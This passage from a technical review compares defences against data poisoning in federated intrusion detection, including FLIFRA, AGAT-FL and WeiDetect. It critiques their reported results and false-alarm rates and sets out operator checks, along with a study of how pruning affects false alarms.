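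The filter on each client uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each record. Unusual records take fewer splits. Before training, the client removes a fixed share of its records, between 1% and 5% in the tests, starting with the most unusual. Anley and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the clients it has compromised, so a malicious client can skip this step. An honest client would run the filter and might remove its own rare but harmless traffic.

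They tested the system with at least 100 clients per round, uneven data and several shares of poisoned clients. With 40% poisoned, the F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | WeiDetect | FLIFRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2018 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| BoT-IoT | 82.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.9% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

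FLIFRA did best on two datasets. WeiDetect did better on the third, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Anley and colleagues nevertheless say that FLIFRA consistently outperformed all the other methods.

They report false alarm rates only in a separate test of the filter's settings, and only as upper limits:

| Share of records the filter removes | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
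|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 95% | below 3% |
| 2% | above 90% | below 1.5% |
| 1% | about 85% | below 1% |

It's unclear whether these figures describe the intrusion detector or the filter. If they describe the filter, a false alarm is a clean training record that it removed. If they describe the detector, a rate just under 3% would mean almost 30,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign flows a day. Anley and colleagues give no comparable rate for plain averaging or any other defence, so we can't tell from the test whether FLIFRA reduced false alarms.

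FLIFRA also makes training slower. On BoT-IoT, a round took 2.2 minutes with FLIFRA and 1.2 with plain averaging. FLIFRA needed about 40 rounds instead of 50, which works out at about 88 minutes of training, compared with 60 for plain averaging, although Anley and colleagues say that the faster convergence offsets the longer rounds.

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* (2025) uses a more elaborate form of trust that accounts for relations between clients. The server builds a graph linking clients that communicate with each other or have similar traffic. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each client's neighbours, computes trust scores from past losses, anomaly scores and accepted updates. The server then weights each client's update by its trust score. To build the graph, the server needs some information about each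 client's traffic, which gives up part of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

This method, AGAT-FL, also rejects outlying updates. It measures how far each update is from earlier legitimate ones, allowing for how much each value normally varies. It rejects an update if this distance exceeds the mean for the round by more than $\lambda$ standard deviations, with $\lambda$ typically 2 or 3. This can fail completely in a small federation, because none of $n$ values can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above their mean. For eight clients the limit is 2.65, so with $\lambda$ = 3 the server would never reject an update.

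AGAT-FL reached an accuracy of 94.0% on N-BaIoT and 91.0% on CIC-ToN-IoT, compared with 89.2% and 86.7% for plain averaging. The researchers did not compare it with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. Its four main scores on CIC-ToN-IoT are identical to the scores for an unattacked model in another table, so the main comparison on that dataset may not measure resistance to poisoning. Under the strongest attack in that other table, accuracy fell to 79.5%. The researchers report precision but no false alarm rate.

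### Why the rankings are uncertain

WeiDetect, FLIFRA and AGAT-FL were each tested by the people who designed them. Designers usually know best how to tune their own method, and they choose the data, the attacks and the competing defences. These advantages can change which defence ranks higher. In the label-flipping test above, WeiDetect beat Krum by 12 points on one dataset. But when Anley and colleagues tested both with 10% poisoned clients, Krum beat WeiDetect on all three datasets, for example by 96.0% to 93.0% on CIC-IDS2018.

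In the same test, WeiDetect scored below plain averaging on two datasets. As the share of poisoned clients rose from 10% to 40%, its F1 on CIC-IDS2018 fell by only half a point, while plain averaging's fell by more than eight. This pattern is expected when a defence discards a fixed number of clients. With few attackers, it also discards useful training from honest clients, but it can exclude more attackers as their number grows. The researchers did not test this explanation.

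The FedSecure study by Alkazaz illustrates how difficult the hardest conditions are. With 40% malicious clients and severe label skew, meaning that the clients had very different mixes of classes, FedSecure's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.43 for Krum. This is a large improvement, but an F1 of 0.70 can still mean many errors. If it is the F1 for attack traffic, a detector that caught every attack would have only 54% real alarms (0.70 / 1.30), and one that raised no false alarms would miss 46% of the attacks.

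Thein and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of false alarms under robust aggregation rules. When malicious clients flipped benign labels, the median and trimmed mean either kept false alarms rare or produced constant ones, depending on how the clients' data differed. Lavaur and colleagues found that the harm depends on the data and training settings, which suggests that no single ranking of defences will apply to every federation.

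### What it costs to exclude an honest client

The backup client in the example looks suspicious because its traffic differs from everyone else's. Excluding it removes its evidence that large transfers at night can be harmless. Suppose the eight clients have 1,000 such transfers in their training data. The backup client has 900, all benign, and the others have 100, of which 60 are data thefts. If the detector can't tell the thefts from the harmless transfers, it learns an attack probability of 60/1,000, or 0.06. Without the backup client, it learns 60/100, or 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag every backup, including the excluded client's.

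This is inferred from how training works and has not been measured, though several studies support parts of it. *WeiDetect* acknowledges that honest clients with poor data or too few samples of some classes produce models that resemble malicious ones. The two groups were close together in the middle rounds of training, and the method deliberately removes both. By the final rounds, most of the honest models had separated from the malicious ones, which suggests waiting several rounds before excluding a client permanently.

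In *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection*, the server rejected 22.4% of updates on N-BaIoT and 28.1% on CIC-ToN-IoT. The researchers count these rejections as saved communication and don't separate those of honest clients from those of malicious ones. They describe one mistake, in which a client with a sudden but legitimate rise in traffic looked like a backdoor attacker, and they responded by changing the filter's sensitivity. They also warn that the system could penalise new clients, which have no history, and clients that take part irregularly.

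Rey and colleagues' experiment used no defence, but it gives the closest measurement of how exclusion affects false alarms. Their federated autoencoder's false alarm rate was two to three percentage points higher for a device left out of training than for devices that took part. The increase could be much larger for a device whose traffic no other client has, or much smaller if other clients have similar devices.

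Wrongly excluding a client is easier to correct in a federation of a few companies than in one with thousands of home gateways. The server's operators can ask a company why its update was unusual, and the company can explain, for example, that it installed a new backup system. While they investigate, the operators can also reduce the client's weight instead of setting it to zero, although this leaves a real attacker with some influence. None of these defences works with ordinary secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

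### What an operator can check

Before installing a new global model, each client can run the old and new models on the same benign traffic and compare their false alarm rates at the threshold it uses. This can reveal an increase in false alarms whether or not a malicious update caused it. The client keeps its traffic private and doesn't have to trust the other clients. A client that the server has wrongly excluded can also detect the increase this way.

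Operators should calculate the rates separately for each type of device. Suppose thermostats produce 0.1% of benign flows, and an attacker makes the new model flag everything they send:

| Device type | Share of benign flows | False alarm rate, old model | False alarm rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| All other devices | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

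An operator might dismiss the overall increase as chance, but the increase for thermostats would be obvious. The test needs enough traffic from each device type. If a model flags none of 3,000 independent benign flows, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Successive flows from one device are often similar, so collecting traffic on several days and from more than one device is safer.

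The test traffic also has to be benign. An operator can record it from new or freshly reset devices on a separate network, or have an analyst check it. Using traffic that the old model didn't flag would count that model's missed intrusions as benign and leave its false alarms out of the comparison. The test should include rare events such as backups and software updates, because problems with them may not show up in ordinary traffic.

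Operators should run both models on known attacks too, since a model that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero. If either result is clearly worse than before, the client can keep the old model while the server's operators look for the cause. They should be careful with results clients report, because a malicious client could invent a high false alarm rate to block a good model.

A higher rate isn't proof of poisoning. Clients may have installed new devices, or someone may have altered the model after training. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, studied pruning, which sets many of a neural network's weights to zero so that it can run on small devices. The study involved neither federated learning nor an attacker. Biswas trained five copies of an intrusion detector on CICIoT2023, a dataset with benign traffic and 33 types of attack, and removed 80% of the weights in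 different ways:

| Detector | Benign records flagged, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 28.6% ± 4.2 |
| 80% removed from every layer | 56.3% ± 42.7 |
| First layer left intact, 80% removed from the others | 30.8% ± 6.4 |
| 80% removed overall, with one limit for all layers | 34.0% ± 8.0 |

Even the unpruned detector raised far too many false alarms for practical use. Removing the same share of weights from every layer almost doubled the average false alarm rate. Some pruned copies flagged more than four in five benign records, while others stayed near the unpruned rate. The first layer had only 192 weights, and this method left 38, which cut almost half of the layer's filters off from the input.

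In one comparison, the share of benign records flagged as attacks rose from 32.1% to 82.1% after pruning, while the F1 for telling attacks from benign traffic rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972. These figures imply that benign traffic made up only about 5% of the test records, so F1 alone would hardly have reflected the increase in false alarms.

Biswas found two ways to limit the damage from pruning. One is to leave the first layer intact or use a single limit for the whole network (the last two rows of the table). The other is to recalculate the averages that the network uses to standardise its internal values, which needs only unlabelled training data. Recalculating them lowered the share of benign records flagged from 56.3% to 33.3% without changing any weights. An operator can tell whether pruning caused the extra false alarms by testing the global model before and after it.
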